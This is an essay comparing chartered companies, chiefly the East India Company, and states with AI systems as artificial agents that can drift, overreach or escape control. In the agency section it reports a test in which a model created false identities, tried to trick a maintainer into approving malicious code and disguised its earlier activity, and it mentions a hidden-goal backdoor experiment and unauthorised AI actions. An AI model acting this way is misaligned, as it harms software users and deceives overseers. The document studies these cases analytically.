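# Chartered Companies, States and AI Systems: Historical Analogies for Losing Control of Powerful Artificial Agents

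## What is being compared with what?

People create companies and states, which then own land, sign contracts and treaties, and go to war in their own names. Many outlive their founders, and a few have grown stronger than the people who should have been in charge of them. Historians, political theorists and AI researchers have therefore used them as precedents for advanced artificial intelligence. The simplest version of the claim is that people have built powerful artificial agents before and lost control of some of them. An artificial agent in this sense is anything people make that acts in the world in its own name, whether a state, a company or an AI system.

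The usual example is the English East India Company, which London investors set up to trade with Asia and which received its charter in 1600. By 1803 the company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, according to a 2026 New York Times essay by the historian William Dalrymple, reprinted in DT Next as *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*.

A ruler or parliament creates a chartered company by granting it a charter, which fixes its rights, its monopoly and how long it may last. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener likened the charter to a patent, which gives an inventor a limited monopoly. The East India Company's monopoly covered all English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. It is less clear what else the charter allowed. According to Dalrymple's essay, it authorised colonies and war from the start, while the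 Publishers Weekly review of *The Anarchy*, his 2019 book on the company, describes wording so ambiguous that later directors could claim jurisdiction over all English subjects in Asia.

The company also had joint-stock ownership. Investors put money into a common fund, received shares in proportion to their investment, and could sell those shares without breaking up the business. So the owners kept changing while the company continued, and most of them did not help run it.

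That left them relying on other people. Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. They study the relationship because the agent often knows more than the principal and wants something different. The shareholders were principals to the directors, who were principals to the company's employees in India, months away by sea. For much of the eighteenth century, the directors supervised these employees from a London office with as few as 35 staff. AI researchers use the word "agent" in another sense, so "delegate" is the safer term for the economists' meaning.

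In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define it in their standard textbook. This definition covers people, robots, software and probably even thermostats. The term "AI agent" now tends to be used more narrowly, for a program that receives a goal and works towards it over many steps, such as running code, visiting websites or sending messages, without a person approving each step.

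Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Researchers sometimes try to produce it deliberately to study it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described such a project in 2023 at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The researchers wanted a model with a public goal of giving helpful and harmless answers and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They planned to test whether a standard training method would remove the hidden goal. Misalignment depends on whose intentions are used as the standard, so a system that does exactly what its developer wants is not misaligned with that developer, whatever it does to everyone else.

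### Three comparisons

Writers who bring up the East India Company in connection with AI are often doing quite different things with it.

Some people treat a company or a state as a model for an AI system, with those who chartered the company corresponding to the AI's developers. The question is whether something made for one purpose can come to pursue another. A speaker on Edge, a website that publishes talks by scientists, argues that corporations and nation states are early artificial intelligences with "emergent goals of their own", which may not match the goals of their founders, their owners or the people who sustain them.

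Others treat a chartered company as a model for an AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than for the software it sells. In a Bloomberg column that also ran as The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), Gautam Mukunda describes the East India Company as a "company state", a chartered company that also held powers of government, such as war, taxation and justice. He fears that AI firms are competing for power on that scale. On this reading, the AI itself is more like the company's regiments, an instrument that the firm uses. The danger does not depend on misalignment, and would be greater if the firm's systems obeyed it perfectly. Mukunda distinguishes this worry from the fear of a power-hungry AI, remarking that the industry's leaders warn about such an AI while showing that they understand the motive well themselves.

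One can also treat companies and states as the setting that AI enters, rather than as things it resembles. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) uses the resemblance but gives equal weight to the order of events. In his account, states and corporations came first, their power made it possible to build AI, and they will still dominate the world in which it operates. He asks how these older artificial agents and the new ones will deal with each other, and where that leaves human beings.

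It is easy to slide from one of these comparisons to another, because the same episode can be used for all of them. In 1858 the British Crown took over the East India Company's territories and army. If the company is a model for an AI system, the episode suggests that overseers can recover control of something that has outgrown them, even very late. If it is a model for an AI company, the episode suggests that a government can nationalise one. If companies and states are the setting, it suggests that whatever a company builds with AI may end up in the hands of a state, which would not reassure anyone who fears the state more than the company. One of these conclusions can be true without the others. For example, someone could be confident that Congress can take over OpenAI and still doubt that anybody, including Congress, could switch off a system OpenAI had built.

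### Drift, overreach and escape from control

The phrase "outran their makers" is also imprecise. Suppose a landowner goes abroad and leaves her farm with a steward, with written instructions to collect the rents, keep the buildings in repair and buy land when he can get it cheaply. After ten years he has bought out most of the neighbours, half the valley works for him, and people bring him their quarrels to settle. The landowner wanted a tidy farm and now has something like a small principality, though every purchase followed her instructions. This is an example of drift, the growth of an institution or system into a role its makers did not intend, whether or not it breaks a rule.

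Then he borrows against the estate to build a mill. The letter does not authorize him to borrow, and he does not ask. This is overreach, which means acting beyond the authority the landowner granted.

She writes to dismiss him, but by now the tenants pay their rent to him personally, the lender will call in the loan if he goes, and nobody else understands the accounts. She has every right to sack him, but doing so would ruin her. This illustrates escape from control, where those entitled to correct or stop an artificial agent can no longer do so without suffering more harm than they can bear.

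These things need not happen in that order, or together. A steward who pockets a week's rent and loses his job the next morning has overreached without escaping control. An honest steward may become impossible to replace without ever breaking a rule. If the letter had told the steward only to do whatever the estate required, nobody could have said where drift stopped and overreach began. A royal charter as ambiguous as the one Publishers Weekly describes presents roughly the same difficulty.

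Whether an agent has escaped control depends on what the owner can afford. A richer landowner could have paid off the lender and hired an accountant, so the same steward might be beyond control under one owner and merely disobedient under another. Escape also depends on who is entitled to give the orders. If the tenants are wretched but the landowner is content and could dismiss the steward tomorrow, the steward has not escaped control, though the tenants may reasonably not care about the distinction. An AI takeover goes much further than the steward's case, where the valley still has magistrates even though the steward is free of his employer. In a takeover, AI systems hold decisive power instead of people, and people cannot take it back.

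### Where the idea came from

The comparison is much older than computers. On the opening page of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as "an Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the natural men it was meant to protect. He compared it to watches and other automata, which move themselves by springs and wheels.

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler proposed that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People keep improving machines because each improvement benefits them, and he supposed that humans would eventually live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans, well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge. The letter doesn't mention companies or states, but it contains an early version of the idea behind escape from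 control. Butler recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, that would prove human servitude had begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined machines that cannot act for themselves and conquer mankind by using people as their organs.

Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought Butler's remarks were figures of speech more than science. In his 1950 book, which likened charters to patents, he brought organisations back into the comparison. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", Wiener argued, it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. He regarded armies and corporations as machines too, and thought that entrusting a decision to one carried the same risk as entrusting it to a metal device. He illustrated the risk with W. W. Jacobs's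 story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. In Wiener's view, a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions just as literally, and one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. However, he did not expect the machines of his day to seize power. He thought the governing machine proposed by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, in *Le Monde* in 1948 was far too crude to achieve autonomous control over humanity, but he worried that some people would use it to control the rest.

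In *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), which takes its title from Butler, the historian of technology George Dyson drew a line from Hobbes to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers. Dyson argued that Hobbes's Leviathan had always been a distributed organism, closer to a computer network than to a single robot. Weber's *Evolutionary Idea*, published in the Los Angeles Times that year, reported his view that machine intelligence was already present in the mass of computers communicating with one another.

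The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, made the claim more exact by arguing that corporations meet Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. He argued that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its own founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He did not extend this to tiny firms, because he thought their actions could not be distinguished from those of their creators. Kuipers rated the risk of robots taking over the world as very small and thought the artificial agents worth worrying about were the corporations that already existed.

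Runciman (2017) brought the argument to AI researchers in *States, corporations, thinking machines*, a talk at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In a book published six years later, he proposed that modern states and corporations had already remade human life once, in what he calls the First Singularity.

By 2026 the comparison had become common in the press, which mostly likened technology companies, including AI firms, to chartered companies. In February Business Today's *‘Bigger than nations’* (2026) reported Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, as saying that Big Tech now wields power like the East India Company's. Mukunda's column and Dalrymple's essay followed in the summer. In September Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, wrote of an "AI Raj", after the name for British rule in India,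 in which private firms take on public functions as the East India Company once did. The colonisers in this version are AI companies, and the territory they are taking is humanity's accumulated knowledge. Stanger had used the phrase for a somewhat different target in an essay a year earlier. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of that essay, *AI Raj* (2025), she compared the company's slow colonisation of India with the rapid spread through American public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in the second Trump administration.

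## In what sense are states and companies artificial agents?

Every comparison between the East India Company and an AI system assumes that the company itself acted. A sceptic could say that only individual people acted. Clerks copied letters, soldiers fired muskets, directors voted, and "the Company" was a convenient label for all of them. If so, the comparison fails, because people in London lost control of other people in India, not of an artificial agent.

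### Hobbes and the person of the state

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man, part by part. Magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move them. Counsellors are its memory, its members' riches are its strength, equity and laws are "an artificial reason and will", and civil war is its death. He compares the agreements that first joined these parts to God's words at the Creation, "Let us make man".

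Comparing a state to a body does not explain how one official's act becomes an act of the whole. An ambassador's signature on a treaty, for example, binds millions of people who have never heard of him. Hobbes addresses this in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated". He defines a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. Someone who speaks for himself is a natural person, and someone who speaks for another is a "feigned" or "artificial" one. Hobbes took the idea from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant a disguise or mask.

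The representative, whom Hobbes calls the actor, gets his authority from an author, who agrees to accept as his own whatever the actor says and does within that authority. A client who authorises her lawyer to settle a claim cannot disown the settlement because she dislikes the figure. In a state, everybody authorises the same representative. 3:16 AM's *A Quentin Skinner Approach to Liberty* explains that individuals covenant with each other to authorise a sovereign, which may be one person, a group or all of them together. The covenant enables what was only a multitude to declare war, borrow money and keep a promise after everyone who made it is dead, because somebody always has the right to act for it. The sovereign promised nothing in this covenant and so cannot break it. Hobbes concluded that subjects who complain of the sovereign's acts are complaining of their own, which leaves them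 with almost no right to correct the state they made.

Hobbes also allowed an overseer to act in the name of something without a mind, such as a hospital or a bridge. Such things cannot authorise anybody, so the overseer's authority comes from whoever owns or governs them.

Scholars disagree about what the artificial person is in Hobbes's scheme. The historian Quentin Skinner remarked that Hobbes defines the state as "One Person", but that it is far from clear what he means. Read literally, the sixteenth chapter seems to apply the term to the representative, such as the king or parliament, rather than to the state. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, argues against both Skinner and Runciman that Hobbes compared the commonwealth to an artificial man and an artificial God but never to an artificial person. In his view, the commonwealth also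 includes the multitude, the individual people whom the sovereign represents. Lawyers now use "artificial person" for the state or company itself, as Runciman does. This looser usage does little harm if one remembers that somebody has to act on behalf of the state or company.

### Strong without being clever

Runciman says Hobbes's artificial man, the state, isn't really a robot, because people can see and touch robots, and the giant made of small human figures on the frontispiece of *Leviathan* is only a picture. He tries out the idea that the state is an algorithm, like a recipe, which people can't eat although they can eat what it produces. He rejects Dyson's suggestion that Hobbes had imagined something like a distributed brain, because Hobbes thought the state moved as a watch does and never credited it with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than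 the people in them, which was one reason he preferred monarchy. He knew that a monarch might be stupid too, so the state had to work even under a stupid ruler.

Runciman says the state has "superagency". Its decisions are about as good or bad as human decisions usually are, but their effects are on a scale that no individual could reach. For example, a government can destroy a city with judgement no better than that of a man who breaks his neighbour's window out of dislike.

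A group can pool its members' strength, their thinking, or both. Runciman describes an exercise from management courses that requires both, in which a team has to cross an imaginary river on a few pieces of paper. The members must combine their physical efforts and agree on a plan. In his account, the slaves who built the pyramids supplied collective strength but had no say in the plan, while a team of architects can think collectively and leave the lifting to others.

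Superagency is much older than Hobbes. Runciman grants that the Roman Empire had it and that the Catholic Church still does. But he thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with their own ancestors, because people can replicate them. Pre-modern institutions were very hard to transplant, whereas roughly the same modern blueprint has made countries as different as Denmark and South Korea prosperous. As the modern forms spread, economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the First Singularity, adapting the futurists' word for a coming moment when machines transform what it is to be human. He worries that in a second one, states and corporations might ally with AI and leave people out.

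The name overstates Runciman's argument. He lists the other usual explanations, including the scientific revolution, the Industrial Revolution, capitalism and luck, and claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change. The comparison with mechanical copying is also loose. A copied computer program is the same program, but someone who copies a constitution still has to find judges, clerks and taxpayers who will make it work, and Runciman admits that this has proved harder than many people imagined.

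### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

If the state is no cleverer than its members, it may seem to have no views apart from theirs. For Hobbes, a monarchy wills whatever its king wills, and an assembly forms its will by voting. In his passage on the social contract, quoted in the seminar handout *Authorization* (2013), people give their strength to a man or assembly that can "reduce all their wills, by plurality of voices, unto one will". A majority vote can do that for a single question, but it can fail when as few as two questions are connected.

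Suppose three directors of a trading company must decide whether to send out a ship. They have agreed that it should sail if and only if the port is safe (P) and the cargo will sell (Q).

| | P: the port is safe | Q: the cargo will sell | P and Q: the ship should sail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the directors think the port is safe, most think the cargo will sell, and most deny that both are true. These majority views contradict each other even though each director's own views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

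To act on its judgements, a company has to make them consistent. Only four sets of answers are consistent: yes to everything, no to everything, yes to the port alone, or yes to the cargo alone. Each includes at least one answer that most of the directors reject. If the board votes on the port and the cargo and then draws the conclusion, the ship sails, though two directors out of three think it shouldn't. If it votes only on sailing, the ship stays at home, and the board must either overrule a majority about the port or the cargo, or have no settled view of why it decided not to sail.

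The result is odder with a third condition. Suppose the ship also needs a reliable crew, and each of the three directors doubts a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a board that decides by voting on the conditions sends the ship, although all three directors believe it should stay in port. This can happen without anyone being careless. A board might approve the port in January and the cargo in March, then find in June that its earlier votes commit it to a voyage that hardly anyone wants.

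The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used results of this kind in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which set out their theory of the subject. A group agent is an organised group that forms its own judgements and goals, which need not match those of its members, and acts on them. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the members' attitudes can still determine the group's, but only when taken as a whole. The group's answer to a question does not generally depend on the members' answers to that question alone. For example, if Ben comes to doubt the port as well as the cargo in the original case with two conditions, he still opposes the voyage, so opinion about sailing remains one for and two against. But the port no longer has a majority, so a board that goes by the conditions now keeps the ship at home.

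According to List, an agent needs more than judgements. It must represent how the world is, represent how it would like the world to be, and be able to act on the world in light of both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A company's accounts and reports can represent how the world is, though Kuipers thinks most of what a company knows is in the minds and skills of its people. A company's plans and budgets can serve as its desires.

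List argues that social scientists cannot make sense of some organisations without treating them as agents. Economists explain firms as agents that maximise profit, and theorists of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If an explanation requires some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

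It is doubtful that we "cannot do without" treating a firm as an agent. An economist may do so for convenience, as an astronomer treats a planet as a point, but someone investigating why a particular firm made a blunder will usually start by asking who took part in the decision. The discursive dilemma supports List here, because it describes a case where knowing what each of those people thought about the voyage would lead to the wrong prediction.

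### From boards to software

List's three conditions for agency do not require a biological body, so he concludes that an agent's hardware can be biological (people and animals), electronic (robots) or social (companies and states). He therefore regards a group agent as a special case of an AI system, one whose hardware consists of people.

List also points out that the directors' attitudes make up the board's attitudes, whereas nobody's attitudes make up those of an AI system. Its designers and operators only help to cause them, as parents help to cause the character of an adult child. If List is right, a sufficiently autonomous AI system is more separate from the people around it than a company is.

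In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) counts an agent as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls which one it takes. Control means that the agent's goal makes the difference to what it does. For example, a voter who raises her arm because she intends to vote yes would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention if the circumstances had been slightly different. List argues that a computer may have several options at the level of goals even if its circuits allow only one next step, and he says the same about brains. He leaves open whether any existing AI system meets these conditions, but says that companies arguably do.

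This is a modest sort of free will, without consciousness or moral understanding. It gives us a way to ask whether a system's goals explain its behaviour, which people worried about misalignment also need to know.

### Is it only a figure of speech?

The philosopher John Searle distinguished the purposes that something really has from those it has only "as if". For example, people who call a lawn thirsty do not believe that it wants a drink. As Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez used this distinction against the idea that companies are agents. He argued that individuals have conscious minds in which beliefs and intentions literally exist. Companies have no such minds, in his view, so people can ascribe intentions to them only by analogy or by decree, as when lawyers agree to treat a company as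 if it had intentions.

List accepts that being easy to describe as an agent is different from being one, but he treats the first as evidence of the second, though not proof. He does not think that finding an underlying mechanism refutes this evidence, since human intentions have neurons underneath them too. Whether this answers Velasquez depends on whether a goal requires a conscious mind. Velasquez defines goals so that they require one and List does not, and no observation of how companies behave will settle which of them is right. Kuipers concedes much to the sceptic but still counts corporations as agents. He doubts that they are conscious in any meaningful sense and denies that they have a conscience or an imagination, so he would rather call them "legal agents" than "legal persons".

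For questions of control, whether something can find another way to reach its goal matters more than whether it is conscious. A company that is refused a licence may hire a lobbyist, sue the regulator or move to another country, whereas a lawn that is no longer watered won't go looking for water. People who want to stop the company have to plan for these responses, whether or not it is conscious.

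Another objection is that only individuals act. H. D. Lewis argued this shortly after the Second World War, when people were debating whether the Germans as a whole were responsible for Nazi atrocities. He thought that respecting individuals meant acknowledging that they alone act and answer for what they do. Velasquez similarly held that a company's acts always originate in its members. Fourie counters this view with the philosopher Peter French's account of a company's "internal decision structure", its organisation chart and rules for what counts as a corporate decision. This structure combines what many people do and intend into a decision by the company.

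An individualist can answer that people wrote those rules and people follow them. Directors who send out a ship against their own judgement do so because they agreed to follow the conditions, and they could agree to stop. That is true, and List's theory is compatible with it. But predicting where the ship will be next month still requires knowing the procedure as well as the directors' opinions of the voyage. Kuipers makes a similar point about Apple's dismissal of Steve Jobs. He grants that it can be described as a political struggle among senior managers, but the struggle was also how the company reached its decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does.

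The individualists have a stronger case about how common this is. The dilemma proves that a board's judgements can differ from those of its members, but not that they often do. Many firms, not only the tiny ones that Kuipers left out, do what the founder wants, and anyone who wanted to change their behaviour would do better to talk to the founder.

### What lawyers mean by a person

Lawyers have long disagreed about the nature of corporate personality. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sorts their theories into a few families. On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a number of people who have agreed to act as one, and "person" is shorthand for their arrangements. The fiction and concession theories both trace the corporation to the state, but the first stresses that lawyers invented the person and the second that the state granted it. The US Supreme Court broadly took this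 view in the Dartmouth College case of 1819, describing a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Realists reply that a corporation comes to have its own interests and identity, which legislators recognise rather than invent.

The concession theory is attractive for chartered companies because it gives the ruler the right to stop them. If a company exists by the ruler's grant, the ruler can attach conditions to the grant or let it lapse. But a parliament that gave a company its legal existence may be unable to use this right, because abolishing the company would now do too much damage.

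Realism about legal persons also differs from List's realism about agents. Legal personality is a poor guide to agency. Chesterman mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have legal personality, though the river is presumably not an agent. A smuggling ring can have plans, a division of labour and strict internal rules without having legal personality. The American philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that courts and legislators had managed without an agreed theory of legal personality, and sometimes without any theory, and that theorising had more than once hindered them.

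Chesterman thinks the legal personhood of corporations doesn't justify making AI systems legal persons. He argues that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to the humans in it, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Making such a system a legal person would help its makers avoid liability. If a self-driving car were liable for its own crashes, the manufacturer could tell the victims to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing.

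List is less confident about tracing responsibility to individuals, even for companies. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Dozens of people can contribute to a disaster while each bears only a little of the fault. List would have held the company itself responsible. He thinks AI could create similar gaps in responsibility, and that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents, or someone else takes on the liability, or both.

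### A thermostat, a crowd, a company and an AI agent

The definition of an artificial agent depends on the phrase "in its own name", especially in hard cases.

A thermostat may pass Russell and Norvig's broad test, but List thinks that saying it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer over-interprets the device, because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is arguably simpler. He says the same of a chess computer. People also don't hold a thermostat accountable for a cold house.

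List does not count the people walking down a street at a given moment as an agent, although a crowd may do far more damage than a thermostat. They have no shared beliefs or goals that would help to explain where they are going. Nor does he count striking workers as an agent merely because they act together. In Hobbes's terms, a crowd is a multitude that nobody represents. If the crowd elects a committee, gives it a fund and lets it negotiate, the crowd has started to become an agent.

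A large company meets both criteria. It owns property, makes contracts and appears in court under its own name, and its procedures can produce decisions that belong to no single member. A shell company, which may be nothing more than a name on a register, meets only the legal one because it just serves someone else's goals.

Critics doubt that current language models have beliefs, since the same model may give different answers when a question is worded differently. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who treat this as largely an empirical question, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found internal representations of space and time that stayed stable across prompts. Enactivists, who ground agency in how living things maintain themselves, object more firmly. According to Fourie, two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that present language models are not agents because they do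 not set their own boundaries or norms of survival. Companies might not meet that standard either.

The behaviour of AI systems gives more reason to say that they have goals. Fourie describes a cyber-security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie acknowledges that a single incident is only anecdotal evidence. But it would be hard to explain what the model did without mentioning what it was trying to achieve, whereas a thermostat's behaviour can be explained without mentioning goals.

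Chesterman points out that electronic agents already make contracts under American law without being legal persons, and that the law treats an algorithm's mistake as its user's, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. In Hobbes's terms, the AI agent is an actor and someone else is the author. This works while the system does only what it has permission to do. Hobbes held that someone who pretends to have authority binds only himself, a rule that is awkward to apply to software with no money and no legal existence. Fourie notes that after recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody had attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to a particular agent, either the company or its developers.

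AI systems act in their own name only in the practical sense that they do things no person chose or approved, and other people have to deal with the systems as the source. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses a similar standard when it proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on what the systems do and does not claim that they are persons.

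AI systems can be compared with companies and states because people made all three, and all three can act in ways that no one person's goals explain. But every act of a company or state has so far needed people to carry it out, whether by signing an order, loading a ship or firing a musket, and any of them could refuse, resign, talk to a newspaper or do the job badly. An AI system, once running, may need very little human participation. This difference may not last. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* considered whether AI systems could be members of group agents. If they can, a company could keep its name, property and legal standing while fewer and fewer of its members were human.

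## How did the English East India Company become the ruler of Bengal?

On 24 September 1599 a group of London merchants met at Founders' Hall and resolved to trade directly with India. Dutch merchants had already sent two large expeditions to Java, and the Londoners did not want to leave the whole trade to them. They asked Queen Elizabeth for a charter, but she was negotiating peace with Spain and did not want to offend it, so she did not grant one until 31 December 1600. By 1772 their company ruled Bengal and Bihar, which had around 30 million people before the famine of 1770.

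### What the first charter allowed

The charter granted the Earl of Cumberland and 215 other men the monopoly on trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. Each year they were to elect a governor and 24 "committees", individuals whose successors became the directors. The Company could make rules for its employees and fine or imprison anyone who broke them, provided the rules did not conflict with English law. Ilbert (1922), in *The Government of India*, thought the drafters had modelled these powers on the by-laws of ordinary towns and trading corporations. The monopoly ran for fifteen years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm.

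Dalrymple's essay in DT Next lists waging war among the powers granted by this charter, but that seems to be a mistake. The abstract on British History Online includes no such power. The closest is a clause letting the Company send out six good ships and six pinnaces a year, with 500 sailors, unless the royal navy was going to sea. According to a note introducing an extract from the text, *Charter of the East India Company*, the omission put the Company at a disadvantage to its Dutch rival, which had explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy.

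The Company's captains used force beyond what its charter expressly allowed. Dalrymple reports that they did so from the first voyage in 1601. Ilbert remarks that international law hardly reached beyond Europe, so that competing for trade meant fighting for it. Over the next eighty years, the Crown responded mainly by granting the Company the powers the charter had left out.

### Forts, courts and soldiers

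The first powers the Company gained were disciplinary. Fines and imprisonment did not keep order on long voyages, so from 1615 the Company could authorise its commanders to apply martial law at sea. From 1623 it could give its chief officers similar powers on land, with a jury in capital cases. In the same year the Dutch killed a group of English merchants at Amboyna, in the spice islands, and the Company had to withdraw from the archipelago and concentrate on India.

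Charles II's charter of 1661 went much further. It put the Company in command of its own fortresses, let its governors judge everyone living under them, and allowed it to make peace or war "with any people that are not Christians" in the places where it traded. In 1669 Charles handed over Bombay, which the Crown had received in his wife's dowry, for a rent of £10 a year. The Company could enlist any willing royal soldiers there. Later charters allowed it to mint coins (1677), raise an army (1683) and appoint admirals (1686). But the 1683 charter also reserved to the Crown sovereignty over the forts and the right to decide on peace and war whenever it chose to intervene.

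England's rulers had financial reasons to be generous to the Company. When the Dutch paid £85,000 in compensation for Amboyna and other losses, Oliver Cromwell borrowed £50,000 of it for state expenses, and later governments made the Company lend them money in exchange for its privileges. Josiah Child, who dominated the Company after the Restoration, persuaded James II to buy some of its stock.

Company officials in India were sometimes slow to use their powers. The charter of 1661 gave the Company judicial powers, but the council at Madras did not use them until 1678, when it resolved that the charter entitled it to judge everybody under its authority. It then began hearing cases in the fort's chapel on Wednesdays and Saturdays. The historian Douglas Peers (2012) recounts that by the late 1680s the Company had put down a rebellion at Bombay and was at war with both Siam and the nawab, or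 governor, of Bengal. At Madras, its officials decided who could carry an umbrella, and in 1687 the Company gave the town a mayor and twelve aldermen on the model of Plymouth.

Despite all this, the Company was not strong. It needed the Admiralty's help to keep its sea routes safe, and its settlements survived largely because local rulers found the trade useful. Parliament could also hurt it badly. In 1698 the Company's opponents obtained an Act that created a rival East India company, and the two merged only about ten years later.

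### Permission from the Mughals, war with the French

The Company also needed the permission of Indian rulers to stay in India. In 1715 it sent John Surman to the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar with presents worth 200,000 rupees. Surman asked for trading concessions, but *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) shows that he also wanted powers of government, including the right to mint rupees at Madras, permanent rights over the towns around Calcutta, and authority to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes within the Company's jurisdiction in Bengal.

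The emperor issued a grant in 1717. The directors had been very agitated about the embassy, which was spending more each month than Calcutta spent on its garrison, but once it succeeded they congratulated Surman and gave him £5,000. Others in the Company's service could conclude that the directors would reward an expensive initiative if it succeeded.

By then the Mughal Empire was breaking up. The emperor Aurangzeb had died in 1707, and within a few years the governors of rich provinces such as Bengal were running them largely for themselves, while still professing loyalty to Delhi. Military commanders took over elsewhere. The most formidable were the Marathas of western India, who had poorer lands but better armies. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) describes what followed as a market for protection. The commanders demanded money from the rich provinces, whose rulers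 often preferred to pay one strong neighbour to keep a worse one away. A foreign company with soldiers could also sell protection.

The English East India Company built up its forces to survive war with the French, who captured Madras in 1746. The French governor, Joseph-François Dupleix, then showed how much a trading company could gain by taking sides in Indian politics, winning a commercial monopoly in parts of the south between 1748 and 1751. The English company's men copied him, and they could now use their forces for more than fighting the French.

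### Plassey and the tax grant

In 1756 Siraj-ud-daula, the young nawab of Bengal, captured Calcutta. Robert Clive recovered it with troops from Madras, and the nawab agreed to a treaty on 9 February 1757. Clive and the Company's committee in Calcutta then plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and the Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, to put Mir Jafar on the throne. At the Battle of Plassey that June, Mir Jafar held back his troops and Clive won.

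Roy accepts that Indian merchants and bankers often had more in common with the Company than with the Indian nobility. He doubts that this decided the outcome, because Indian rulers depended on bankers just as heavily and the bankers and the Company often distrusted each other. He also rejects the idea that cunning Europeans deceived innocent Indians, noting that old Indian manuals of statecraft recommended intrigue as a weapon of war.

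The people who made this bargain were in Calcutta, and the directors could learn of it only months later. Those in Calcutta could have cited the charters of 1661 and 1683 as their authority, since both allowed war on non-Christian rulers, but neither war clause mentions choosing the next ruler. British politicians were not calling for an Indian empire. Roy quotes the historian P. J. Marshall's finding that, for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream opinion in Britain condemned conquest as contrary to the interests of a trading company. Muir (1915), who collected the documents, used "power without responsibility" as the heading for the years 1756 to 1765.

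After Plassey the nawabs depended on the Company's army, which made further gains easier. In 1760 the Company acquired three districts, Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong. In 1764 it won a harder battle at Buxar, against an alliance that included the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. The following year Shah Alam appointed the Company *diwan*, the official who collected the revenue, for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, on terms that Clive settled in person. The nawab kept the rest of the government in name. Because the Company was short of trained administrators, Indian officials and tax farmers still collected most of the revenue.

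### Revenue for troops, troops for revenue

With the taxes of Bengal the Company could pay an army, and with the army it could hold Bengal and threaten the next province. Roy's estimates of yearly state revenue, in millions of pounds, show how this went:

| | 1707–09 | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 | 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British territories | – | 3 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Indian states | 38 | – | 14–21 | – | 13 |

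These figures are rough, especially for the Indian states, whose accounts are hard to find and interpret. Some of the shift between the rows reflects land changing hands. But the total also fell, to between £22 million and £29 million in 1800, even as the Company's revenue grew.

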